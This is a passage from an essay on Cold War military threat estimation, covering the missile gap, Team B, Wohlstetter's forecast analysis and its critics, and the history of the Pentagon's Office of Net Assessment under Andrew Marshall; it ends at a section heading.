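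In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter recalls a 1958 National Planning Association study that took this reasoning to an extreme. The study estimated that no more than 200 warheads would be needed against a large country's population centres. But it supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million missiles to destroy those. Wohlstetter pointed out that these would have cost more than the entire American national product. No government would go on matching its rival to that point. In the model, r falls as matching becomes more expensive, so "never settles" means only that something outside the formula, usually the budget, has to end the race.

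The political scientist Stephen Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), separates theories in which states respond to the mere possibility of conflict from theories in which they respond to its probability. In the first kind, governments put military readiness ahead of everything else, because an attack is always possible. In the second, they consider how likely an attack is, given factors such as geography and technology, and sometimes accept a little more military risk for economic gains. A planner who prepares for the possible sets k at the highest figure he cannot rule out, and lowers it only when he is nearly certain it is too high. A planner who prepares for the probable keeps k close to 1 and changes it as evidence arrives. He may also lower r if his rival seems unlikely to attack.

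### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies then estimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets could build. Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", recalled that the agencies expected about 150 Soviet missiles by 1961, when the whole American strategic force presented only about 50 targets. His account appeared in a reply that *Foreign Policy* printed with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974).

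The Soviet Union built far fewer. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a secret intelligence estimate that the department later published, records that the Soviets had deployed their first type of intercontinental missile at four launchers, all at one site. In October 1963, analysts still counted only 105 to 120 working launchers of all types, excluding about 15 at a test range.

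McNamara took office in January 1961 expecting to close the missile gap. In a later WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he said that he and his deputy took three or four weeks to discover that the gap favoured America. He recalled a balance of about 6,000 American strategic warheads to 300 Soviet ones. The alarming figures came from the Air Force and had been leaked to Congress, while the CIA's estimate was lower. McNamara thought the Air Force had acted in good faith but misread very scarce evidence. Wohlstetter notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did what he could to make the world believe he had more missiles than he did, a bluff that easily fools planners who assume the worst.

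Alsop's account is awkward for the capabilities rule, because analysts came closer to the truth when they estimated intentions. The estimate of 150 missiles was based on Soviet capabilities. From 1958, he writes, analysts gradually began to estimate what the Soviets meant to build instead, and more and more of them correctly concluded that a gap was unlikely. By October 1960 about 70 per cent took this view.

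Alsop thought President Eisenhower had been reckless to side with the analysts who doubted there was a missile gap. With 30 per cent of the analysts fearing a gap, he argued, doing nothing was like playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the share of analysts who believe something is not the probability that it is true. Alsop's better question was how large a chance of national destruction a government should accept when it can pay to reduce it. Answering that requires some way of weighing probabilities.

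The missile gap is weaker evidence that overestimates drive arms races than it first appears. Alsop complained that Eisenhower kept a ceiling on defence spending and did very little about the estimate, so the most frightening forecast of the period did not produce a matching build-up while officials believed it. The scare may have had a delayed effect, since it helped elect Kennedy, who had campaigned on closing the gap. But McNamara had known for almost two years that the United States was ahead when he urged Kennedy to double the requirement. He was deliberately adding a margin that better intelligence about Soviet missiles would not by itself have removed.

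### Team B and the "window of vulnerability"

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had far more missiles and was fitting them with several warheads that could each strike a different target. In 1976 the CIA allowed a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to assess the secret evidence on Soviet strategic forces independently. The panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, took a grim view of Soviet intentions and complained that government analysts paid too much attention to technical data about weapons and too little to what Soviet leaders wanted.

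According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), official estimates then began to state that the Soviet Union rejected mutual deterrence and aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". They also rated Soviet missiles as more accurate, which mattered because a warhead has to land close to a missile silo to destroy it. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land.

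Podvig checked the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | About 470 metres before Team B, about 400 metres afterwards | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions, first tested in 1977 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
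| Strength of Soviet silos | 5,000 pounds per square inch, with some estimates of 15,000 to 25,000 | 1,500 at most, and 150 or less for about 40 per cent of silos |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | About 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200 to 6,500 planned for the 1980s |

The government was overestimating the first missiles' accuracy even before Team B argued that its estimate was too low, so the revision increased the error. The estimate of 10,000 warheads assumed that the Soviet Union would not keep to the SALT II arms agreement.

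These errors supported a theory about American weakness. With enough accurate warheads, the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in their silos with only a fraction of its own. An American president would then have few weapons able to hit the remaining Soviet missiles, and if he attacked Soviet cities, the Soviets could destroy American ones. Those who accepted this argument expected a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived. In a 1981 intelligence estimate, a well-executed Soviet strike with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the main American missile force, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s.

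Podvig used the Soviet figures to recalculate the results of such an attack. He found that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American estimates had given it ten years earlier. By then the United States had responded with the MX land-based missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. Podvig regards the American build-up as largely a reaction to the Soviet one.

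Better data on accuracy would not have fixed one weakness in the theory. American submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value without land-based missiles. The number of silos the Soviets could destroy was close to what Smith called a gross capability, because the count left out most of the American force that would have struck back.

American analysts also inferred Soviet aims from the size of the build-up, and Podvig thinks they were wrong. The records show heavy investment in surviving an attack, through stronger silos, mobile missiles, early-warning radars and radiation-resistant electronics. The Soviets also dropped a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, which a government preparing to strike first would have been unlikely to do. Their old missiles were so vulnerable that they were of little use except in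 a first strike. Putting several warheads on missiles in stronger silos was meant to leave enough for retaliation, but Washington saw these missiles as preparation for winning a nuclear war.

This resembles McNamara's action-reaction cycle, but Podvig's evidence supports only part of it. He attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to inertia in its military industry. For example, the Soviet Union deployed three different new missiles largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. If he is right, the United States overreacted to a programme that was not mainly a reaction to the United States.

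### Wohlstetter's count of the forecasts

Wohlstetter had attacked the whole theory two years before Team B met. He wrote that supporters of arms control believed American officials regularly overestimated Soviet forces, built weapons to meet an even worse case, and so forced the Soviets to respond. To test the claim about overestimates, he collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He could compare 51 of them with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. He chose these statements over intelligence estimates because the secretary used them to justify his programmes and had said that the top of his range was higher than the highest intelligence estimate.

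Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The table shows how often the middle and the top of each range turned out too high.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle too high | Top too high | Middle of forecast as a share of the actual number, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
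| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | not given |

Soviet deployments exceeded the middle of the American estimate in 49 of 51 cases and exceeded its top in 42. The errors were larger when counting only the new weapons each forecast predicted, without those the Soviets already had or were visibly building. On that measure, the real increase in intercontinental missiles was three times the middle forecast, and the increase in submarine missiles was double. The forecasts did not improve even as American intelligence did. In the model, if k were 0.67 on both sides and r were 0.5, forces would settle at about 150 instead of 200.

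The 1963 intelligence estimate contains the same kind of error. Analysts forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1969, but by Podvig's count the Soviets had 1,254 in 1970. The analysts wrote that the Soviets did not appear to want to match American numbers and would probably build at a moderate pace, and McNamara said much the same in public in 1965. Wohlstetter thought Americans had attributed their own strategic theory to the Soviets, assuming they would stop at a few hundred missiles because that many could destroy enough cities to deter an attack. Judging intentions had corrected the missile gap, but within five years it led analysts to badly underestimate the Soviet force.

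Wohlstetter argued that even a real overestimate need not cause a build-up. McNamara rejected a large missile defence for American cities chiefly because the Soviet Union could add enough missiles to overwhelm it. Expecting a larger threat made the defence look futile, so the United States did not build it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers partly because early studies underestimated the missile threat, assuming that intercontinental missiles would not matter until the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast might have made the programme look pointless.

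He also denied that the United States had been racing. In constant 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half between the end of the 1950s and 1972, but their average explosive power fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. Soviet spending meanwhile rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter called this a competition, but saw no sense in calling it a race when the two sides were moving in different directions.

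The military historian Michael Howard thought that Wohlstetter "tore to pieces the thesis of the arms control lobby" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). Howard added that Wohlstetter pursued opponents so fiercely that there was sometimes "a distinct whiff of burning in the air".

### What his critics answered

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, an advocate of arms control, replied in *Foreign Policy* that Wohlstetter had set up a straw man, since no serious analyst thought that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter gave no source for his one quotation containing the word "invariably", and the closest published sentence they could find, by the physicist Herbert York, did not include the word. They argued instead that Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, then too quick to expect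 mass production, and then surprised at how long production went on. In their view, the missile forecasts Wohlstetter studied showed only the last of these errors.

They also argued that he was wrong to count only missiles, because the threat from a missile force also depends on accuracy and the number of warheads per missile. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said the Soviets might have independently aimed warheads by mid-1971 if they pushed their technology hard. The Soviets first deployed them in 1974. Halperin and Stone said such forecasts had been used to justify Safeguard, an American missile defence system. They added that a government can make a small threat look large, whatever its classified forecasts, because officials can choose which secret estimates to make public.

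The best evidence for the critics concerns Soviet missile defences, which Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts did not cover. Paul Nitze had been deputy defence secretary under Lyndon Johnson and later sat on Team B, so he was no ally of the arms controllers. He recalled that at one point in the early 1960s the United States expected the Soviets to deploy some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and none that was clearly short-range. Nitze wrote that the United States put multiple warheads on its Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles partly to get through these expected defences.

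McNamara's 1967 statement to Congress shows worst-case planning in this decision. He acknowledged the evidence was uncertain, but said the United States must "plan our forces on the assumption" that Soviet cities would have some missile defence by the early 1970s. He repeated this in 1968, and Halperin and Stone report that within a year almost all intelligence analysts accepted that the more widespread of the two suspected systems could not stop missiles. The other never spread beyond Moscow. The United States went ahead with multiple warheads anyway, and by the mid-1970s it had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles.

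Nitze did not conclude that McNamara's theory was right. He pointed out that the Soviets gave up their plans for a dual-purpose system, meant to shoot down both aircraft and missiles, because it would have been ineffective against the new American weapons. The expected Soviet defences had led the United States to build up, and its number of warheads still rose, but in this case the Soviets reacted by building less.

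Later critics of McNamara have gone further than Wohlstetter. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, say they found no evidence that the Soviet Union or Russia reciprocated American restraint. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Their institute favours modernizing American nuclear forces, and many of their witnesses are former officials who ran the programmes in question, so their verdict on American conduct deserves some caution.

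But they also cite more detached work. A 1995 study for the Office of Net Assessment concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the needs of its own defence industry mainly determined how many weapons it built. That agrees with Podvig's reading of the Soviet records. A history of the arms competition that the Pentagon commissioned, completed in 1981, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected any sweeping theory of action and reaction.

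### How far the record supports McNamara

The simple model does not fit total forces in the Cold War. It predicts that two rivals who overestimate each other will build up together, but American strategic spending fell for more than a decade while Soviet spending rose. Brown's remark describes a Soviet Union with a very low r, building steadily for reasons of its own. His rule is limited, however, because nobody can observe how many missiles the Soviets would have built if the United States had stopped at 200 in the early 1960s instead of going on to 1,000.

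Wohlstetter's score of 49 out of 51 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts were not independent, because officials were predicting the same Soviet build-up year after year and making much the same mistake. His warhead figures end in 1972, when the United States was still installing multiple warheads on its missiles, and his budget figures end before the build-up of the late 1970s and 1980s. He did refute the claim that American officials regularly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles and bombers, but his evidence does not refute the narrower claim that some exaggerated fears led to expensive and threatening weapons.

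The errors follow a pattern that neither side in the 1974 debate emphasized. American officials tended to underestimate how many launchers and bombers the Soviets would have, and to overestimate qualities that they could not easily see, such as accuracy, the strength of silos and the ability to shoot down missiles. Once reconnaissance satellites were in orbit, officials could count silos and correct their forecasts every year, although forecasters were slow to learn. Photographs could not show how accurately a missile would hit a target 8,000 kilometres away. Planners had more freedom to assume the worst about such qualities, and the strongest cases of overreaction were to Soviet missile defences in the 1960s and Soviet accuracy in the late 1970s.

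## What is net assessment, and how is it done?

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of two sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends. It is meant to diagnose a rivalry, not to prescribe a programme. Paul Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, explains the name with a business analogy. Just as a firm subtracts costs from gross revenue to find net earnings, an assessor sets American actions against a rival's to see where the two stand. Bracken, a Yale professor who spent many years working with people who use the method, calls it a practice, which people learn by improving particular skills.

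Net assessment began as an attempt to produce the net estimates that Abbot Smith had found missing in 1956, by combining intelligence about the rival with knowledge of American plans in one place.

### Why force counts were not enough

The National Security Council already had a small group that compared American and Soviet nuclear forces. Thomas Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, dates it to January 1953, just as President Eisenhower took office. Each year the group estimated the effects of a nuclear war fought no more than two years ahead. After its January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that such a war would bring practically total economic collapse and leave some 65 per cent of the population needing medical care, which most of them could not get. In December 1964 Robert McNamara asked for the group to be abolished, saying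 it duplicated the work of his own office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the White House agreed the following March.

The group covered only one kind of war. Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND, wanted a way to compare military power more generally and doubted that anyone had one. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that a country has military power only in relation to a particular opponent in particular circumstances. To say that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960 meant little if other countries' forces had grown too. Published comparisons listed men, divisions, bombers and ships and left readers to draw their own conclusions, which Marshall called an evasion of the problem. In 1940 Germany quickly beat British and French forces that looked equal to its own on paper. Marshall was not sure that power can be ranked. If A is stronger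 than B, and B is stronger than C, A may not be stronger than C, for example because A and C would have to fight somewhere that C can easily supply and A cannot.

He did know of one measure that went beyond counting. Analysts had drawn maps of Asia showing how far from home the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied over the existing transport system. The line where the two were equal ran well inside the continent, even in places as difficult as India's northern borders, where many people assumed China had the advantage.

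Marshall thought planners avoided such calculations by copying their rivals, a habit he called the "symmetry syndrome". When an opponent bought bombers, they tended to buy bombers too, even though air defences might have been the better answer. Copying spared military leaders from working out how a war would go, so they could concentrate on their main peacetime worry, protecting their budgets and their officers' careers. In the arms-race model, a planner who copies sets r near 1 without asking what the extra weapons would achieve. Marshall credited McNamara's analysts with weakening the habit, because they chose weapons by estimating the outcomes of specific battles. But their estimates assumed that both sides would fight equally well, and Marshall pointed out that real wars are full of blunders and bad doctrine.

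In 1972 Marshall wrote a classified report for the Air Force on long-term competition with the Soviet Union, which has since appeared in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). It contains his most direct criticism of worst-case planning. Planners have a more or less fixed sum to spend, and if they spend it freely on very expensive hedges against unlikely developments, they have too little left for likelier dangers. The United States could afford this habit when it was far ahead. By 1972 the Soviet Union was spending about as much as the United States on strategic forces, and Marshall thought the habit was crippling.

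### How the office came about

By 1971 President Nixon was dissatisfied with what the CIA told him about Soviet forces. That November he set up a Net Assessment Group within the National Security Council staff to help his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and Marshall became its head. A Pentagon directive that December also provided for a director of net assessment in the Defense Department.

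For more than a year the idea made almost no progress. A memo from Marshall, filed with Kissinger's (1973) order, *Program for National Net Assessment*, lists the delays. In August 1972 Marshall's group proposed a study of how efficiently the United States and the Soviet Union ran their armed forces. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected that nobody had a well-understood method for such studies. In October Kissinger agreed to start, but only after the presidential election, and then a meeting was cancelled. Marshall reported that the effort serving Laird inside the Pentagon had "never really produced anything". He gave Kissinger five options, including giving up. Another was an interdepartmental committee to define net assessment, which he thought would produce little of value and would be useful mainly as a ploy to get the departments involved. Three weeks later, in March 1973, Kissinger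 chose the committee and ordered it to define the process and propose methods by 15 May.

The committee's paper, which Marshall oversaw, said that the main role of net assessment should be diagnosis, meaning clarifying emerging problems and opportunities. In June 1973, Kissinger recorded the president's approval of the paper's recommendations in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. Only Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dissented. According to Skypek, Moorer thought the concept was still vague and that civilians should not assess military matters.

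Marshall also benefited from his friendship with James Schlesinger, a former RAND colleague who became defence secretary that summer and wanted net assessment to develop as a separate kind of analysis. In October 1973 Marshall moved to the Pentagon as its director of net assessment, and by the end of the year responsibility for commissioning assessments had passed from the White House to the defence secretary.

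The 2009 version of the directive that governed the office charges the director with assessing the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities and potential in comparison with those of other countries or groups of countries, to identify threats and opportunities for the United States. An ordinary threat estimate covers only the other side and does not look for opportunities. Because the office worked directly for the defence secretary, it could ask for information about American forces, which removed much of the obstacle that Smith had described. It did not always get that information, and Skypek reports that the armed services were sometimes reluctant to give a civilian office evidence of their own weaknesses.

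### Working through an assessment

Bracken describes six perspectives that make up the method and Skypek describes four "pillars", and neither requires a fixed order of work. In practice, an assessor has to choose a competition first and write the diagnosis last. American efforts in the 1970s to compare the US and Soviet military establishments illustrate the steps in between. The office's own assessments from those years are largely classified, so some of the reasoning below shows how an assessor could have used the evidence, not what the office concluded.

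The first task is to decide which competition to study. Some assessments cover a region, such as the Middle East, and others a kind of warfare, such as war at sea. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first national assessment, a comparison of what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate comparable military forces. According to Skypek, the work began with the two countries' ground forces. A worst-case planner in 1973 would have started from a surprise Soviet missile attack and asked which American forces would survive it. That question concerns a single day, whereas comparing costs helps show which country can keep up the competition for longer.

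Choosing the wrong competition to study can undermine the rest of a net assessment. Bracken recalls that in the 1970s General Motors studied Ford and Chrysler closely because it understood them, but Toyota and Nissan were the rivals that would take its customers.

The assessor then sets a horizon, often 20 to 25 years. Bracken points out that China's forces change little from one year to the next, yet China went from almost no missiles facing Taiwan to more than 800 in the two decades to 2006. Marshall thought existing forces were a good guide to the first four or five years, since most of a military budget pays for continuing earlier decisions. Beyond that, he wrote, a forecaster needs to understand how the rival makes decisions.

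In the mid-1970s, American analysts estimated what Soviet men and weapons would have cost at American prices. By this measure, Soviet programmes had been larger than American ones for several years and the margin was growing. The Soviet Union outspent the United States by three to one on strategic forces and by about 75 per cent on general-purpose forces, while spending on support forces was nearly equal. The spending a country needs depends on what its forces have to do, but a worst-case planner would extend these trends and treat the gap as the amount by which American spending had to rise.

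Pricing Soviet forces in dollars also distorts the comparison. If a Soviet conscript costs his government a tenth of what an American soldier costs, analysts who price a million conscripts at American wages will report ten times what the Soviet government pays. The figure gives a rough idea of the size of the Soviet forces, but little idea of the strain of maintaining them.

An assessor has to study how each side's organisations behave to judge the strain and guess what will come next. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed the development of Soviet forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. They concluded that the usual explanations were substantially wrong, because these assumed that Soviet leaders chose forces to fit a doctrine and met no resistance from below. Under Stalin, the Soviet military journals hardly discussed new doctrine, yet his government started the atomic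 bomb and missile programmes and the great expansion of air defence. In the mid-1950s the journals were full of debate, but the forces barely changed. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against spending more on rockets, Western analysts classed him as a conservative thinker. Marshall thought the man was mostly doing his job as spokesman for the tank forces.

According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Loftus and Marshall found that the German invasion had inclined the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence and on nuclear weapons for regional use. Air defence was a separate service with exceptional standing, and the ground forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, did not share the US Air Force's enthusiasm for intercontinental attack. This may help explain why the Soviets built so few intercontinental missiles at the time of the missile gap. Analysts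 who assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many as it could had attributed the US Air Force's priorities to the Soviet government.

RAND ran a planning game in which teams designed American and Soviet forces over several years. Even when the rules limited how they could divide their budgets, the players built forces far tidier than real ones, scrapping obsolete weapons quickly and pursuing one clear policy. A worst-case planner makes a similar mistake when he assumes that the Soviets spend every rouble where it will hurt the United States most. Bracken writes that Soviet money tended to go to design bureaus with political influence or prestigious staff, and Podvig found support for this in Soviet records.

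Next the assessor looks for asymmetries, meaning differences that give one side an advantage. The most important one in this case came to light in 1976, when the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence from 6 to 8 per cent to 11 to 13 per cent. Its analysts had learned that Soviet factories were much less efficient at making weapons than they had assumed, so the same forces cost the Soviet economy nearly twice as much as they had thought. An assessor would ask how long the Soviets could sustain that burden, whereas someone looking for the worst case could take the new figure as proof that they were preparing for war. The burden was some reason to worry about Soviet intentions, since a government that accepts it cares a great deal about military power, but it did not make the Soviet forces any stronger.

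In his 1972 report, Marshall had told planners to look for such differences by asking where the United States was ahead and what problems the Soviets had. He thought the United States could probably induce the Soviet Union to spend more in some areas, leaving it less for weapons that threatened Americans more seriously. Air defence is an obvious candidate, given how much the Soviet system already favoured it. A planner who hedges against every Soviet strength has no reason to ask about Soviet weaknesses and may end up competing where the Soviets are strongest.

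An assessor also has to learn how the rival measures the balance. In 1958 Eastern and Western delegations met to discuss preventing surprise attack. The Western side wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers. The Soviet side insisted that no surprise attack was possible without first mobilizing ground forces, and wanted inspectors in Central Europe. Each side argued that the other was wrong. Marshall suggested that the West could have offered a trade, in which the Soviets would watch Western ground forces and the West would watch Soviet missiles. He thought nobody proposed this because negotiators assumed that a fair agreement had to treat both sides identically.

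This step matters most for deterrence, because a Soviet leader deciding whether to attack would rely on Soviet calculations. In a 1982 article, which Skypek quotes, Marshall warned that those calculations would probably use different scenarios, objectives and measures of effectiveness from American ones. A worst-case planner uses his own measures and assumes the result is the enemy's plan, as American analysts did in the "window of vulnerability" scare.

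Beliefs about the balance can also be badly out of date. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther wrote that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, as leaders in six countries had told him that summer. Within months Japan proved them all wrong.

The assessor then lists what he does not know. For any estimate of future power, Marshall's list included the wars that might happen, the technology each side would have, how skilfully each would fight, and whether allies would act together. For the cost comparison, the largest unknown was the size of the Soviet economy. If analysts think the country produces 100 roubles and spends 12 on defence, they put the burden at 12 per cent. If it really produces only 75, the burden is 16 per cent. Marshall suspected that the CIA's estimate of the burden was too low, partly because the agency overestimated the size of the economy. In 1989 the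 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the figure the government had been publishing, and Western analysts thought even this was incomplete. Historians and economists still disagree about the true share.

Worst-case planning does the most damage in its handling of unknowns, because a planner who fills each gap with the most alarming value ends up with a very unlikely combination. Suppose five independent unknowns each have a one in five chance of taking their worst value. The chance that all five do is about one in 3,000. The unknowns in a real assessment are seldom independent, so the true chance may be higher, but the planner has not tried to estimate it.

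Bracken gives an example of how much one hidden fact can change an assessment. In the 1950s RAND analysts estimated the threat from Soviet Bear and Bison bombers without knowing that the engines were unreliable and that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. A small number of intelligence officers knew, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The Pentagon officials who read RAND's studies did not know that anything was missing. Forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers were also inflated. Whether the bombers could reach the United States is an obvious question to include in a list of uncertainties, and asking it might have led someone to the officers who knew, though the list alone would not have revealed the engine trouble.

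Assessors explore the unknowns with scenarios, war games, trends and judgement, and rarely use elaborate computer models. Bracken says such models tend to hide uncertainty about how their variables are linked. He prefers simple numbers and hard thought about what they mean. His example is a 1940 British study of fighter losses in the Battle of France. It took analysts two hours and, by his account, helped persuade the government to evacuate its army instead of reinforcing it.

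The last step is diagnosis. In April 1973 Marshall wrote that an assessment should tell senior officials whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what is causing it. On the evidence above, an assessor in the late 1970s could have answered that the United States had a problem because Soviet weapons were numerous and increasing. The problem would probably get worse for some years and then better, because military spending was an unusually heavy burden on the Soviet economy. The causes included rivalry with the United States, but also the political influence of the Soviet arms industry, which American restraint would do little to reduce. A worst-case planner instead produces a requirement, such as the number of missiles the United States needs to be able to retaliate after an attack.

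Marshall sometimes mixed diagnosis with advice. In his 1972 report, he recommended a strategy of steering the competition towards the United States' own strengths. Even an assessment that recommends nothing influences policy, because officials who read that a rival is weak in one area will think of ways to exploit that weakness.

### What the method assumes about intentions

A net assessment considers more than a rival's capabilities. The assessor also studies what the rival's leaders want, what its organisations are used to doing and what its economy can support, to judge which of many possible forces it will build. Kehm's doctrine suits a commander with a battle to fight next month, but over twenty years a large country can do almost anything, and only knowledge of its habits and goals narrows the possibilities.

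Like Kehm, Marshall distrusted explaining a government's behaviour mainly by what its leaders supposedly think, which he called an "intellectualist fallacy". In a large bureaucracy, departments with different aims bargain over decisions, and lower officials often give the leader only a few alternatives. An assessor can study these habits without knowing anyone's private thoughts. The habits also change more slowly than a leader's mind, which partly answers Rosato's objection that intentions are too changeable to plan on. A new Soviet leader in 1975 would have inherited the same design bureaus, air defence service and inefficient factories.

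Net assessment is much less useful for predicting a sudden decision. Bracken treats whether China's leaders will attack Taiwan as an important question, but one separate from the slower changes that net assessment looks for. In 1972, Golda Meir might have had a very good assessment of the Egyptian and Israeli armies and still not known when war would begin.

The method also starts from a judgement about intentions. Skypek writes that net assessors see relations between states as inherently competitive. Marshall's 1972 report described an extended arms competition with the Soviet Union as essentially unavoidable, whatever the arms control talks then under way produced. Marshall did ask analysts to check whether this assumption was sound, but he also recommended explaining to a wider public that the competition was all but inevitable, which was premature before the check was complete. If the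 rival would accept a settlement, an assessor who assumes a long competition may never look for evidence of that.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how often net assessments turn out to be right. Most are secret, no textbook sets out the method, and Skypek says that people learn it mainly through a kind of apprenticeship. Laird and Moorer complained that nobody had defined net assessment, and that complaint has never quite gone away. Marshall replied that the most productive resource in making an assessment is "sustained hard intellectual effort". This is probably true, but it doesn't help readers tell whether a confident assessment is a good one.

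### The office from 1973 to today

Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment until he retired in January 2015, aged 93, and every president from Nixon to Obama kept him on. The office had a small staff and a budget in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, which is tiny for the Pentagon, and it paid outside researchers for much of its work. It assessed the nuclear balance and the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe. In 1977 it identified north-east Asia as a region of growing strategic importance, long before most of the Pentagon paid attention to China. A 1992 assessment by Andrew Krepinevich, a former military assistant to Marshall, helped start the American debate about whether precision weapons and computers were changing warfare as tanks and aircraft had earlier in the century.

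The office's influence depended on the defence secretary. Barry Watts, who worked there, told Skypek that its assessments had the most effect under Harold Brown in the late 1970s and the least under Caspar Weinberger in the 1980s. Donald Rumsfeld often consulted Marshall after 2001.

James Baker succeeded Marshall in May 2015 and directed the office until 13 March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed, moved its staff to other posts and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's strategic priorities. The Pentagon said it closed the office for efficiency and to concentrate on pressing national security problems. Senator Charles Grassley, who had argued for years that the office wasted money on outside contracts and produced too few real net assessments, welcomed the decision.

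In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget and a lower standing in the department. Little about its work since then is public. The lower standing may matter more than the smaller budget. In June 1973 Marshall told Kissinger that net assessment would work if the defence secretary had someone in his immediate office to manage it, and that otherwise it could get caught up in the Pentagon's disputes over who was in charge of what.

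## Has net assessment calmed rivalries or sharpened them?

Net assessment has probably reduced some exaggerated fears inside the Pentagon. But its best-documented uses sharpened rivalries, because Andrew Marshall and the people he trained studied a rival's weaknesses largely to find out where the United States could put pressure on it.

### The case that it calms

A list of an enemy's forces usually looks more alarming than an estimate of how the two sides would fight. In the October 1973 war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* (2011), Egypt, Syria and their allies had about 900,000 soldiers and 4,500 tanks, while Israel had at most 375,000 soldiers, nearly two-thirds of them reservists, and 2,100 tanks. Anyone judging by those numbers alone would have expected Israel to lose, but a net assessor also has to consider training, leadership and supply.

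A long horizon may also discourage panic. The missile gap scare lasted less than four years, so an assessor looking twenty years ahead would have had less reason to treat it as an emergency. Marshall's office bought no weapons, so it gained less from a frightening estimate than an air force that wanted a new bomber did.

The main evidence for this view comes from *The Last Warrior*, a biography of Marshall by Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who had both worked for him. Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, summarizes their case and then attacks it in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014). Krepinevich and Watts say that Marshall saw the weaknesses of the Warsaw Pact's armies early and challenged the "exaggerated threat" to NATO in worst-case intelligence estimates. They say he sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed deep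 ethnic divisions in the Red Army. They also credit him with expecting an easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 and with doubting the plans for the 2003 invasion.

The Warsaw Pact example fits the calming view. But Desch's summary mentions no weapons programme that the Pentagon cancelled or shrank as a result, and Marshall's doubts did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Outsiders can check very little of this, because by 2014 the government had declassified only one of the office's about 25 net assessments, Krepinevich's 1992 report on military technology.

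Some of Marshall's protégés publicly defended the more alarming view. In a 1989 debate in the journal *International Security*, Eliot Cohen challenged analysts who thought NATO was not hopelessly outgunned in Europe. Desch thinks the 1991 Gulf War vindicated those analysts, although a war against Iraq is only indirect evidence of how NATO would have fared against the Soviet Union.

The office's independence also had limits. According to Desch, the office reportedly paid the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), where Krepinevich and Watts worked, almost $3 million a year, about 40 per cent of the think tank's budget. Researchers who depend on contracts to study a rivalry have some reason to find that rivalry important.

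### Competitive strategies

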